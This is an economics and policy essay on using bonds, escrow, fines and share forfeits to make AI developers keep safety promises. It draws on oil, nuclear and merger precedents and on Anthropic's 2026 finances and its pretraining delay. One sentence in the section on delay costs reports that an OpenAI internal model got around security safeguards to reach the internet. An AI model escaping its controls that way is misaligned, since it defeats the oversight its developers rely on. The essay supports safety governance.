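### What happened when Texas required every oil company to post a bond

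The best evidence on screening comes from the oil industry. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas law designed for judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Such a company can take risks that a richer one would avoid, because it can go bankrupt and leave the costs to others. Two-fifths of Texas oil companies had revenue of less than about $86,000 a year.

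Texas had a partial bonding requirement from 1991, and in 2001 it passed a law extending it to every operator. A company could cover all its wells with one bond of $25,000, $50,000 or $250,000, depending on the number of wells. For a surety bond, it paid only a yearly premium. Insurers based that premium on the company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study.

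Texas introduced the requirement in a way that came close to an experiment. Each company had to renew its licence every year in a month assigned by the state, and it needed a bond from its first renewal after the start of March 2002. Similar companies therefore came under the rule up to eleven months apart, for reasons they could not control. Boomhower could compare companies that already needed a bond with those that did not need one yet, and companies that renewed just before the change with those that renewed just after.

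In an online appendix, Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the share of companies leaving the industry by five or six percentage points, from a base of about 10% a year. The smallest companies left in the greatest numbers, with 28% of the smallest fifth leaving in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. The rate among the largest fifth stayed at 7%. Output at the smaller four-fifths of companies fell by about 5% when they became bonded. Renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output in the three years before or the three years after, so renewal alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

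Companies leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the change and about three a month after it. Violations of state rules fell by about 23%. These comparisons are weaker than the ones for exits and output because they rely more on what happened before and after a single date, when other things may have changed too. But violations of water protection rules fell only among small companies, as one would expect if the bond was responsible.

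The companies with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and larger companies with better records took over most of their production. Boomhower concludes that the production that was lost was expensive and may have cost society more than it was worth.

Texas got these results because the bonds, though small for a large oil company, were large for the companies that caused most of the trouble. The rule barely changed what large companies did. A similar requirement might keep a small, careless AI developer out of the market, but the study gives no reason to expect a modest bond to restrain the richest developers.

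### Nuclear decommissioning funds

A coal bond is meant to make it expensive for a company to abandon a mine without cleaning it up. The American system for dismantling nuclear reactors is meant to remove the incentive to abandon a plant, by having the owner set aside the money for dismantling it while it is still earning revenue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sets a minimum sum. For the largest reactors it is $105 million or $135 million in 1986 prices, depending on the design, and the owner must adjust it for changes in the cost of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste.

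The owner of a nuclear plant can pay the whole cost of decommissioning in advance or provide a guarantee, but most have built up a trust fund through regular payments. The fund must be outside the owner's control and separate from its other assets. Owners report on their funds every two years, and every year as closure approaches, and must make up any shortfall. Many utilities collected the money from their customers through electricity bills, so it did not come entirely from the company.

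After a reactor shuts down permanently, the owner can withdraw 3% of the prescribed sum for planning and a further 20% once it has submitted a plan. It can withdraw the rest after giving the NRC a detailed cost estimate for the site. The owner normally has 60 years to finish decommissioning. The NRC releases the land for any use once surveys show that the remaining contamination would expose a person to no more than 25 millirem of radiation a year, a small fraction of what people receive from natural sources.

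A fund like this lowers G, the breach gain, instead of raising F. An owner that abandons its reactor saves little, because it has already paid into the fund and the money can be spent only on the clean-up. Paying in regularly also means the owner doesn't have to find one enormous sum at the start. But the fund covers only an orderly dismantling. It does not penalize an owner for running the reactor dangerously, and accident victims would have to seek compensation from separate liability insurance.

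### Bonds for harm that nobody can estimate

Mining and decommissioning bonds cover work that everyone knows will be needed. In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed extending the idea to harm that might never happen. A company starting a risky project would post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage the project could do. The money would earn interest in escrow, and the company would get it back, with part of the interest, as it showed that the damage had not occurred or would not occur. If the damage did occur, the money would pay for repairs and compensation.

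Suppose experts think that a new chemical could cause up to $100 million of damage, and the manufacturer posts a bond for that amount. If its research later convinces them that the worst case is $40 million, it gets $60 million back. The bond therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to make the product safer and to pay for research into its dangers, which it might prefer not to know about under ordinary liability law.

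The proposal also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. This matters a great deal for AI because tests, such as Anthropic's on biology, may not show whether a risk is low or high. If outsiders must prove danger, a developer with inconclusive tests can go ahead. With an assurance bond, it could still go ahead, but its money would stay in escrow until the doubt was resolved.

The economists Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy set out the difficulties in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993). Many companies could not raise enough cash for a worst-case bond, even for projects well worth doing. A company could still cut corners undetected, and the authority holding the bond might be tempted to find fault in order to keep the money, as Williamson's hostage-holder might. The law can also limit the use of bonds, since courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that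 far exceeds the actual loss.

Shogren and his co-authors therefore saw a narrow role for bonds. They thought bonds would work best where people understood the value of the possible damage, could observe the company's actions and had agreed on a date for returning the money. It would also help if few companies were involved, the damage was reversible and the bond was fairly small. The worst risks from advanced AI do not meet most of these conditions, although few companies are at the frontier.

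James Boyd, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, was more positive about existing bonds. In *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001), he reviewed American rules requiring companies to show that they could pay for environmental damage, and concluded that on the whole the rules improved deterrence and cost recovery. But he found that the required amounts were often too low and that regulators too readily accepted a company's own balance sheet as security. The coal bankruptcies fifteen years later supported his criticism of regulators.

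### Would an AI safety promise meet the same conditions?

Bonds have worked best where everyone could tell when the company had finished. A reclaimed mine must have the right slopes and enough trees, and a dismantled reactor must leave radiation below a set limit. A promise to pause at a danger threshold has no such end point, because the developer might face the same choice with every new model. If thieves copy a model's weights, nobody can undo the theft as a mining company can restore a hillside. A bond would fit narrower promises better, such as running a named test before release, publishing a report by a certain date or installing specified security measures.

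Regulators could set coal bonds because they could estimate the price of moving earth and planting trees, and could hire someone else to do it. They could do the same for some AI promises. If a developer skipped an outside review, they could use the forfeited money to pay for one. But they couldn't hire anyone to pause on a developer's behalf, and there would be no clean-up bill to base the bond on. They would have to base it on either the harm the developer might do, which could range from nothing to a catastrophe, or the developer's gain from breaking its promise, which the developer knows far more about than any regulator does.

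Coal inspectors also visit every month and can see a bad slope. An outsider could check some AI promises as easily, such as whether a report came out on time. Checking others would require access to unreleased models, training records and security systems. Even with full access, an inspector would sometimes face the same ambiguous test results as the developer's own staff. This ambiguity lowers p, the enforcement probability, and makes mistaken forfeits more likely.

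## How large must a forfeit be to hold a trillion-dollar firm?

Outsiders cannot measure exactly what an AI company would gain by breaking a safety promise, but they can estimate it roughly from public figures. If a company worth $1 trillion promised to delay its next model by six weeks, breaking the promise might be worth anything from a few billion dollars to $50 billion. It could be worth far more if the company would lose its lead over rivals by waiting.

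### The finances of the largest developers

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). Investors briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading, Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion* (2026). The share sale raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay's Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Part of that went to existing shareholders who sold their own shares. Anthropic already had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) count in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

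*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the latest results from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. Revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, about twelve times that of the same months in 2025 and equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented computers at short notice and matched its employees' donations. It also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz explains that this was an accounting effect. Anthropic had to revalue some of its notes, a form of debt, because its shares had become more valuable. ABC News instead took the loss as a sign of heavy spending.

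The prospectus puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Other published totals are lower because they include fewer commitments or rely on the first version of the prospectus, from October. Kahn (2026) found at least $475 billion of cloud computing purchases in that version, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

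OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not.

### What six weeks might be worth

An imaginary developer has revenue of $50 billion a year and a valuation of $1 trillion. It has promised to delay its next model by six weeks if a test shows a certain danger, and the test has just shown it. The breach gain, G, is what the developer would save by breaking that promise.

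The developer's revenue over six weeks is about $5.8 billion, which is the most it could lose in sales during the delay. Most customers would stay because its existing models would remain on sale. But some of the loss might come later. If all the developer's growth depends on new models, its revenue would stay flat for six weeks and then grow as it would have without the delay. Compared with having no delay, it would have taken in roughly $6 billion less by the time revenue doubled and roughly $12 billion less by the time it tripled. If the developer has contracts like Anthropic's, most of that shortfall would also be lost profit, since Anthropic owes much of the money for its computing capacity whether or not customers use it.

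The developer's share price gives another way to estimate G. Investors value a company by the profits they expect over many years, so a delay that slightly reduced those profits could cost the developer more than six weeks of sales. If the delay lowered the developer's value by 1%, the loss would be $10 billion, and if it lowered it by 5%, the loss would be $50 billion. These percentages are assumptions, and nobody has measured the actual fall.

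### From the gain to the forfeit

The developer keeps its promise when pF + R ≥ G, so the smallest forfeit that works is

F = (G − R) / p

If a breach does no harm to the developer's reputation and has an even chance of leading to forfeiture, the forfeit must be twice the gain from the breach. The table shows how the required forfeit changes with p, the enforcement probability, and R, the reputational loss. The last row covers the case where a rival takes the developer's lead during the delay and the developer loses a fifth of its value as a result.

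| Gain from breaking the promise (G) | Forfeit if p = 1, R = 0 | Forfeit if p = ½, R = 0 | Forfeit if p = 1/10, R = 0 | Forfeit if p = ½, R = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.8 billion (six weeks' revenue) | $5.8 billion | $11.6 billion | $58 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $10 billion (1% of value) | $10 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $50 billion (5% of value) | $50 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion | $90 billion |
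| $200 billion (20% of value) | $200 billion | $400 billion | $2 trillion | $390 billion |

A developer worth $1 trillion cannot forfeit $2 trillion, and this limits what any forfeit can deter. If a broken promise had a one in ten chance of triggering the forfeit, a developer that staked its entire $1 trillion would expect to lose $100 billion by breaking its promise. It would still break any promise that cost more than that to keep, unless the harm to its reputation made up the difference.

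A reputational loss, R, reduces the necessary forfeit by more than its own size. Each $1 billion of R cuts the forfeit by $2 billion when p is one half, and by $10 billion when p is one in ten. If R is $10 billion, a developer that would gain $10 billion by breaking its promise needs no forfeit to keep it.

Raising p, the probability that a breach leads to forfeiture, is a cheaper way to strengthen a promise than raising the forfeit. If better monitoring and clearer rules raised p from one in ten to one half, the forfeit needed to hold a trillion-dollar firm to a promise that costs it 1% of its value would fall from $100 billion to $20 billion. For a developer that keeps its word but has a 1% chance of losing its bond by mistake, the smaller bond would also cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $200 million.

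Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a company can outgrow a fixed bond. In the third quarter of 2025, a bond of about $1.28 billion would have equaled twelve weeks of the company's revenue. A year later, the same bond would have equaled only about one week's revenue. A forfeit set as a percentage of revenue or market value would have grown with the company.

### If the delay costs the lead

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He adds that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

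A short lead is valuable partly because models earn the most when they are new. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, argues that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If a developer expected a rival to catch up in four months, a six-week delay would remove about a third of that time.

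The stakes rise further if AI models can do much of the work of building their successors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on automating AI research, and the company states in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. In the amended prospectus, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, a developer that starts six weeks late might fall further behind with every generation.

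Anthropic's history suggests that a lost lead need not be permanent. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, yet it is now worth more than $1 trillion. But catching up was easier when people did nearly all the research.

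This uncertainty makes it hard to choose the size of a bond. Suppose regulators think there is a 90% chance that a delay would cost the developer $10 billion and a 10% chance that it would cost $200 billion because a rival would take the market. The average is $29 billion, so if p is one half they might require a bond of $58 billion. That is almost three times what they need in the likely case and about a seventh of what they need in the unlikely one. By the time the developer has to decide, it will probably know how close its rivals are. The bond would therefore fail when rivals were close, which is also when a developer is most likely to cut corners on safety.

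### What Anthropic's delay cost

Anthropic's announced delay gives some evidence of what a developer will accept without a forfeit. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. It has not said how much this cost. Its current models stayed on sale (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so six weeks of revenue would greatly overstate the lost sales.

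Anthropic did not stop its research, and it could use its computers for other work instead of leaving them idle. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. At that rate, six weeks of idle computers would have cost a little over $2 billion, and its spending has probably grown since. The company did give up some of its staff's time. Amodei said it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved, Nolan reported.

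Anthropic's share price shows no sign of a large loss. It rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, adding more than $70 billion to the value of a company worth over $1 trillion. That gain does not measure how investors valued the delay, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, and Amodei announced several other measures and proposals for legislation in the same essay. Investors may also have thought the delay would barely slow the company down.

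The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came to much the same view. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model suggests the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The postponement is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up almost nothing by delaying.

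An interruption earlier in 2026 did more direct damage to sales. Fortune (2026) reported that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in mid-June, and that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $11.6 billion, so even if it had sold nothing for two weeks, it would have lost about $1.8 billion. Its revenue grew by 47% the following quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing, but he mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'.

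OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

All of this suggests G for a short delay in pretraining may be nearer to $1 billion than to $50 billion. But both companies chose their delays, so their leaders presumably thought the benefits were worth the cost, whereas a forfeit matters when leaders want to go ahead. A promise to stop all frontier research, with no end date and with rivals close behind, would cost far more to keep.

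Even a short delay can add up if a developer has to repeat it. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put this rule into the AI Futures Project's model and found that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days in total. That is nearly as long as the six-week delay in pretraining, but it pushes back the whole programme rather than one training run.

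### Fines, settlements and merger fees

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law passed in 2025, already penalizes some broken safety promises. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. The imaginary developer takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The state would have to prove at least 11,600 violations to reach the $11.6 billion forfeit in the table. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

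The European Union's AI Act has the highest limit of the three. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the imaginary developer, 3% is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which a company that sells widely in Europe may fear more than the fine.

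Companies have paid much larger sums. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission over its users' privacy. The case resembles a broken safety promise, and Facebook's revenue the year before was about $56 billion, close to the imaginary developer's. Facebook's shares rose when news of the fine broke, since investors had expected it and some had feared worse. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP agreed to pay the US government and five states $20.8 billion, and it estimated its total costs at more than $60 billion. In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years, though they passed much of the cost on to smokers.

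These cases show that large companies can survive losses of tens of billions of dollars. But BP and the tobacco companies paid because people had already suffered enormous harm. A developer that broke a promise to pause would owe the forfeit even if nothing had gone wrong, and a government might find it harder to demand $20 billion in that situation.

Merger contracts are a closer match, because the companies agree on the sum before anyone breaks a promise. A buyer often agrees to pay a termination fee if the deal falls through for certain reasons. When AT&T gave up its $39 billion purchase of T-Mobile USA in 2011, it paid $3 billion in cash and handed over rights to radio spectrum. In 2013 Verizon agreed to pay Vodafone $10 billion if it could not raise the money to buy Vodafone's share of their joint business for $130 billion. This was one of the largest termination fees ever, but Verizon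 completed the purchase and did not have to pay it.

The last column of the table shows the largest gain each sum would outweigh if the company had an even chance of paying it and no reputation to lose.

| Fine, settlement or fee | Amount | Largest G it would outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum per violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
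| EU AI Act, maximum for the imaginary developer | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion |
| Facebook's privacy settlement | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Verizon's termination fee | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| BP's settlement with governments | $20.8 billion | $10.4 billion |

Only BP's settlement would outweigh a 1% fall in the imaginary developer's value, and none of the sums would outweigh a 5% fall. An even chance of collection is too low for Verizon's fee, however, because both sides would have known whether the deal had closed, and Vodafone would have had every reason to collect. With p close to 1, the $10 billion fee would outweigh a gain of almost $10 billion.

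### Smaller promises

Most promises in a safety framework cost much less to keep than a promise to pause. A developer that publishes a promised risk report late saves some staff time, and anyone can see that it missed the deadline. A promise to finish a three-day test before releasing a model costs at most about three days of revenue. The figures below are invented, and R is zero throughout.

| Promise | Gain from breaking it (G) | Enforcement probability (p) | Forfeit needed (F) |
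|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on time | $5 million | 0.95 | $5.3 million |
| Finish a three-day test before release | $410 million | 0.8 | $510 million |
| Delay a model by six weeks | $10 billion | 0.5 | $20 billion |

The forfeit needed for the report is nearly 4,000 times smaller than the one needed for the delay. That smaller forfeit is close to what American states can already impose, and even a small reputational loss might cover the difference. The forfeit needed for the test is well below the EU's maximum fine.

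A small promise can become expensive to keep if the developer has something to hide. Suppose a promised report would reveal a problem serious enough to lower the firm's value by 1%. Withholding the report would then be worth $10 billion, and a forfeit of $5.3 million would be far too small to deter the developer. A forfeit that grew with time would work better than a single payment. If the developer lost $5 million for the first week and the amount doubled each week after that, a report a few days late would cost it little, but after eleven weeks it would have lost more than $10 billion.

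## What could a developer post, and what limits the amount?

A forfeit of $20 billion deters a developer only if someone could collect it. Companies often cannot pay for the harm they cause, and the law does not require their owners to cover the rest. A developer can address this by posting assets in advance, but the cost of posting them and the amount it can post depend on the kind of asset.

### Why liability for a catastrophe deters too little

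The economist Steven Shavell explained the basic difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident makes them liable for $30,000 or $100,000. The last $70,000 of liability has no effect on them, so they take too little care. They may also take up a dangerous activity that they would avoid if they had to pay in full. They also have less reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never bear.

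The same reasoning applies to a very rich company if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a model, and a safeguard costing $15 billion would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The table shows what the safeguard is worth to society and to the developer, if the developer must pay for any harm up to the value of its assets.

| Harm done by the catastrophe | Value of the safeguard to society | Value of the safeguard to the developer |
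|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

Once the harm exceeds the developer's total assets, any further harm gives the developer no additional reason to prevent the catastrophe. It skips the $15 billion safeguard even when the safeguard is worth $1 trillion to everyone else. The most a developer could actually pay is probably less than $1 trillion, because most of its market value reflects the future profits investors expect, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any victim reached court.

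Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If the law counts the safeguard as reasonable, the developer avoids all liability by installing it. That removes an expected loss of $20 billion (2% of $1 trillion), so the developer will pay $15 billion for the safeguard. It would still not pay for one that cost $25 billion.

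The worst catastrophes might leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem" and notes that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that are correlated with uninsurable catastrophes. Trout doubts that this would work, since such accidents might be hard to find and courts' estimates of the correlation would vary widely. He would instead charge developers a risk-priced fee for each large training run, as part of a government insurance scheme, so that they pay before anyone is hurt and while they still have the money.

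### Limited liability and subsidiaries

Limited liability further reduces the amount a developer can stake. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but people the company harms cannot normally claim the shareholders' other property. This protects parent companies as well as private investors. If the trillion-dollar developer trained and released its models through a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, victims might recover only that $1 billion. The safeguard would then be worth $10 million to the developer.

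Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make a parent company pay for its subsidiary's liabilities. Shavell thinks this reduces risk when the parent has assets of its own and can control what the subsidiary does. Another remedy is to require a minimum amount of assets from any company that carries on a risky business, but this can exclude companies that ought to be allowed in. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but accidents are so rare that the expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out an owner who was willing to pay for the expected damage. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) lists the same drawback. This drawback matters less for the leading AI companies, which have plenty of assets; the worry is that they could keep those assets out of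 reach of liability.

How little a subsidiary owns doesn't matter if a neutral party already holds the developer's money and the promise covers the whole corporate group.

### Why a forfeit for conduct avoids the ceiling

A forfeit can depend on what the developer does, whether or not harm follows. Suppose the developer has promised to install the $15 billion safeguard and will forfeit $30 billion if it releases the model without the safeguard. If the forfeit has a 50% chance of being enforced, breaking the promise costs the developer $15 billion on average, as much as the safeguard. The $30 billion is 3% of the developer's value, whereas under strict liability the threat of losing the entire company was not enough to make it install the safeguard.

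The two penalties differ in how likely the developer is to pay them. Skipping the safeguard raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, so liability can add at most 1% of the developer's $1 trillion in assets, or $10 billion, to the expected cost of skipping it. The expected cost of a forfeit for conduct depends on the chance that someone catches the breach and enforces the penalty. If that chance is one half, the expected cost could be as high as $500 billion. The developer still cannot forfeit more than it owns, but the maximum expected cost no longer shrinks as catastrophes become less likely.

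Shavell does not discuss forfeits for broken promises, so this extends his argument. His closest remedy is direct safety regulation, which works even on a company with few assets if the company must take the required precautions before it starts. Regulation depends on regulators knowing which precautions to require, and forfeits for broken promises have the same weakness. A developer that kept every promise would owe nothing for a danger its promises had overlooked, so liability would still be needed to cover such dangers.

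### Seven assets compared

The table compares ways to back a forfeit of $20 billion. That is roughly the amount needed to hold a trillion-dollar firm to a six-week delay if breaking the promise would gain it 1% of its value and the forfeit has a 50% chance of being enforced. The bankruptcy entries describe the usual position in the United States, though the terms of a particular contract could change them.

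| Asset | Cost of posting it | Limit on the amount | If the developer goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash or Treasury bills in escrow | About $1.2 billion a year | The developer's spare cash | The escrow agent can usually still pay |
| Bank letter of credit | A yearly fee, and perhaps collateral | How much banks will lend to one customer | The bank still owes the money |
| Surety bond | A yearly premium, and perhaps collateral | About $2 billion for some large sureties, more if they share it | The surety still owes the money |
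| Existing shares | The owners cannot sell them, or the developer must buy them | The number of shares that owners will pledge | The shares are probably worthless |
| New shares, issued after a breach | No cash | Whatever share of the company its owners will risk | The shares are probably worthless |
| Founders' personal holdings | The founders cannot sell them | The founders' wealth | Their shares are probably worthless, but their other assets are not |
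| Rights to computing capacity | Little, until a breach | The developer's computing contracts | Uncertain |

### Cash in escrow

An escrow agent would normally invest the developer's cash in something safe, such as Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Suppose the bills pay 4% a year and the developer's investors expect a 10% return on their money. Tying up $20 billion then costs the developer 6% a year, or $1.2 billion, which is 2.4% of revenue if its annual revenue is $50 billion. After a little more than eight years, keeping the bond in place would have cost the developer $10 billion, as much as it stood to gain by breaking the promise once.

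This estimate is probably too high for a company with cash to spare. Investors expect 10% because the AI business carries risks that Treasury bills don't. A developer that already holds billions of dollars in Treasury bills loses little by moving some into escrow, apart from the freedom to spend them in an emergency. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, so $20 billion would have been about 15% of its cash. But a developer short of money might have to give up computers that would have earned it 30% a year, and the same escrow would then cost it $5.2 billion a year.

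In a bankruptcy, creditors can generally claim only what the developer could have claimed. If the developer has broken its promise and the escrow agreement awards the money to someone else, the creditors cannot take it. A penalty that the developer has agreed to pay but has not set aside money for is much less secure. When an American company is liquidated, a penalty that does not compensate anyone for a loss ranks behind the company's ordinary debts, so there may be nothing left to pay it. Courts can also reverse some payments that a company made shortly before it failed, which is a reason to fund the escrow while the developer is financially healthy.

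### Guarantees from banks and sureties

A bank that issues a letter of credit promises to pay when it receives certain documents, such as a ruling that the developer broke its promise. It then collects the money from the developer. If the bank charged an illustrative rate of 1% a year, a $20 billion letter of credit would cost the developer $200 million a year, a sixth of the cost of escrow. But the bank would be relying on the developer to repay it. If the bank demanded the full amount as collateral, the developer would have to tie up $20 billion and still pay the fee.

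Banks also limit how much they risk on one customer. An American national bank generally can't lend a single borrower more than 15% of its capital without good collateral, and letters of credit that guarantee a payment count towards the limit. A bank would need more than $133 billion in capital to issue a $20 billion letter of credit alone, so several banks would probably share it.

The US government accepts surety bonds only from companies that the Treasury has approved, and the Treasury publishes a limit on the size of a single bond from each company. The limit is 10% of the surety's capital and surplus (Federal Register, 2022). The U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024) gives limits of $1.9 billion for Liberty Mutual, $1.8 billion for Nationwide Mutual and $1.2 billion for Hartford Fire. National Indemnity, which belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, has a much higher limit of $21.9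 billion. Chubb, which ranks itself fifth among American surety writers, puts the combined limit of its companies at about $2.1 billion.

One of these companies could therefore back the whole $20 billion on paper, but the others would need partners. The U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026) allows a surety to exceed its limit if other companies reinsure or share the excess. The broker Lockton says in *Contract surety* that sureties commonly share the bonds for data centre campuses worth billions of dollars, and that strong contractors can generally get as much cover as they need.

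But guaranteeing a safety promise would be a different kind of risk, because a builder seldom wants to fail, whereas a developer might decide that breaking its promise was worth forfeiting a $20 billion bond. If the surety couldn't recover the money from the developer, the loss could equal about ten years of underwriting profit for all American sureties, which AM Best's *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for US Surety Insurers* (2026) puts at just over $2 billion in 2024. Insurers already struggle to cover single risks of this size, and S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* predicts that they will lack the capacity to fully cover a data centre site worth $20 billion to $30 billion. A surety would probably ask the developer for a lot of collateral and charge a high premium instead of a low one.

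Offshore oil companies give a rough idea of what guarantees cost. The Interior Department expects its proposal for looser bonding rules to save them about $484 million a year, according to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes to 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations*. That is about 7% of the nearly $7 billion in guarantees that the stricter 2024 rule required, and the implied rate is higher because the proposal would remove only part of them. At 7%, a $20 billion guarantee would cost $1.4 billion a year, slightly more than the escrow, but the richest AI developers should get better terms than a small oil company.

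### Paying in shares

The law professor John Coffee has argued for decades that courts should fine companies in shares when the right fine would be too large to pay in cash. *Crime and the Corporation* (Coffee, 2022) argues that corporate criminal liability in the United States largely fails to deter. In a post for the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2021), Coffee suggests that a court could order a company worth $50 billion to issue shares worth 15% of its value to a fund for victims of crime. The company keeps its cash, so employees and creditors do not suffer. Existing shareholders pay, because each of their shares now represents a smaller part of the company.

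Atkinson (2024), in *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct*, adds that companies can exploit the side effects of cash fines. A company facing a large fine prefers to borrow the money, which makes bankruptcy more likely. Prosecutors don't want to destroy jobs, and under American guidelines they should consider whether the company would survive, so they reduce the fine. In his model, a company that foresees this borrows heavily in advance, pays the proceeds to its shareholders and then misbehaves. If the company has to pay the fine in new shares, the fine does not add to its debts, so prosecutors can set it as high as the harm. The company then has no reason to borrow or to misbehave. The model assumes that prosecutors detect all misconduct, and the fine still cannot exceed the value of the company.

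Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure, and these commitments might protect it in the same way as debt. A government that could demand $20 billion in cash from a developer in a bad year might hesitate for fear of harming the developer's suppliers and lenders. It would have less to fear from demanding shares instead.

Coffee and Atkinson write about punishments that the state imposes after an offence. A developer could also agree in advance to issue shares if it broke a safety promise, although none is known to have done so. Suppose it has 980 million shares and must issue 20 million more after a breach. The recipient would then own 2% of the company. The forfeit would be $20 billion if the company was worth $1 trillion, and $40 billion if it had grown to $2 trillion. Nobody would have to revise the amount, and the developer would gain nothing by dragging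 out a dispute while the company grew. If breaking the promise is always worth about 1% of the company's value, a 2% forfeit with an even chance of enforcement would roughly offset the gain at any valuation.

The developer ties up no cash, so the main cost of posting the shares is the risk of losing them by mistake.

Existing shares work less well as a bond than newly issued ones. If the developer buys $20 billion of its own shares to put in escrow, it spends cash that it could have kept by issuing new shares. If some investors pledge their shares, they alone lose them when the developer breaks its promise, while all the shareholders gain from the breach.

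Shares also have to carry a right to the company's profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), three of its five classes of stock have no economic rights, so forfeiting them would cost its investors nothing. Anthropic's Class N shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no vote, except where the law requires one. Forfeiting Class N shares would transfer wealth without giving the recipient a say in running the company.

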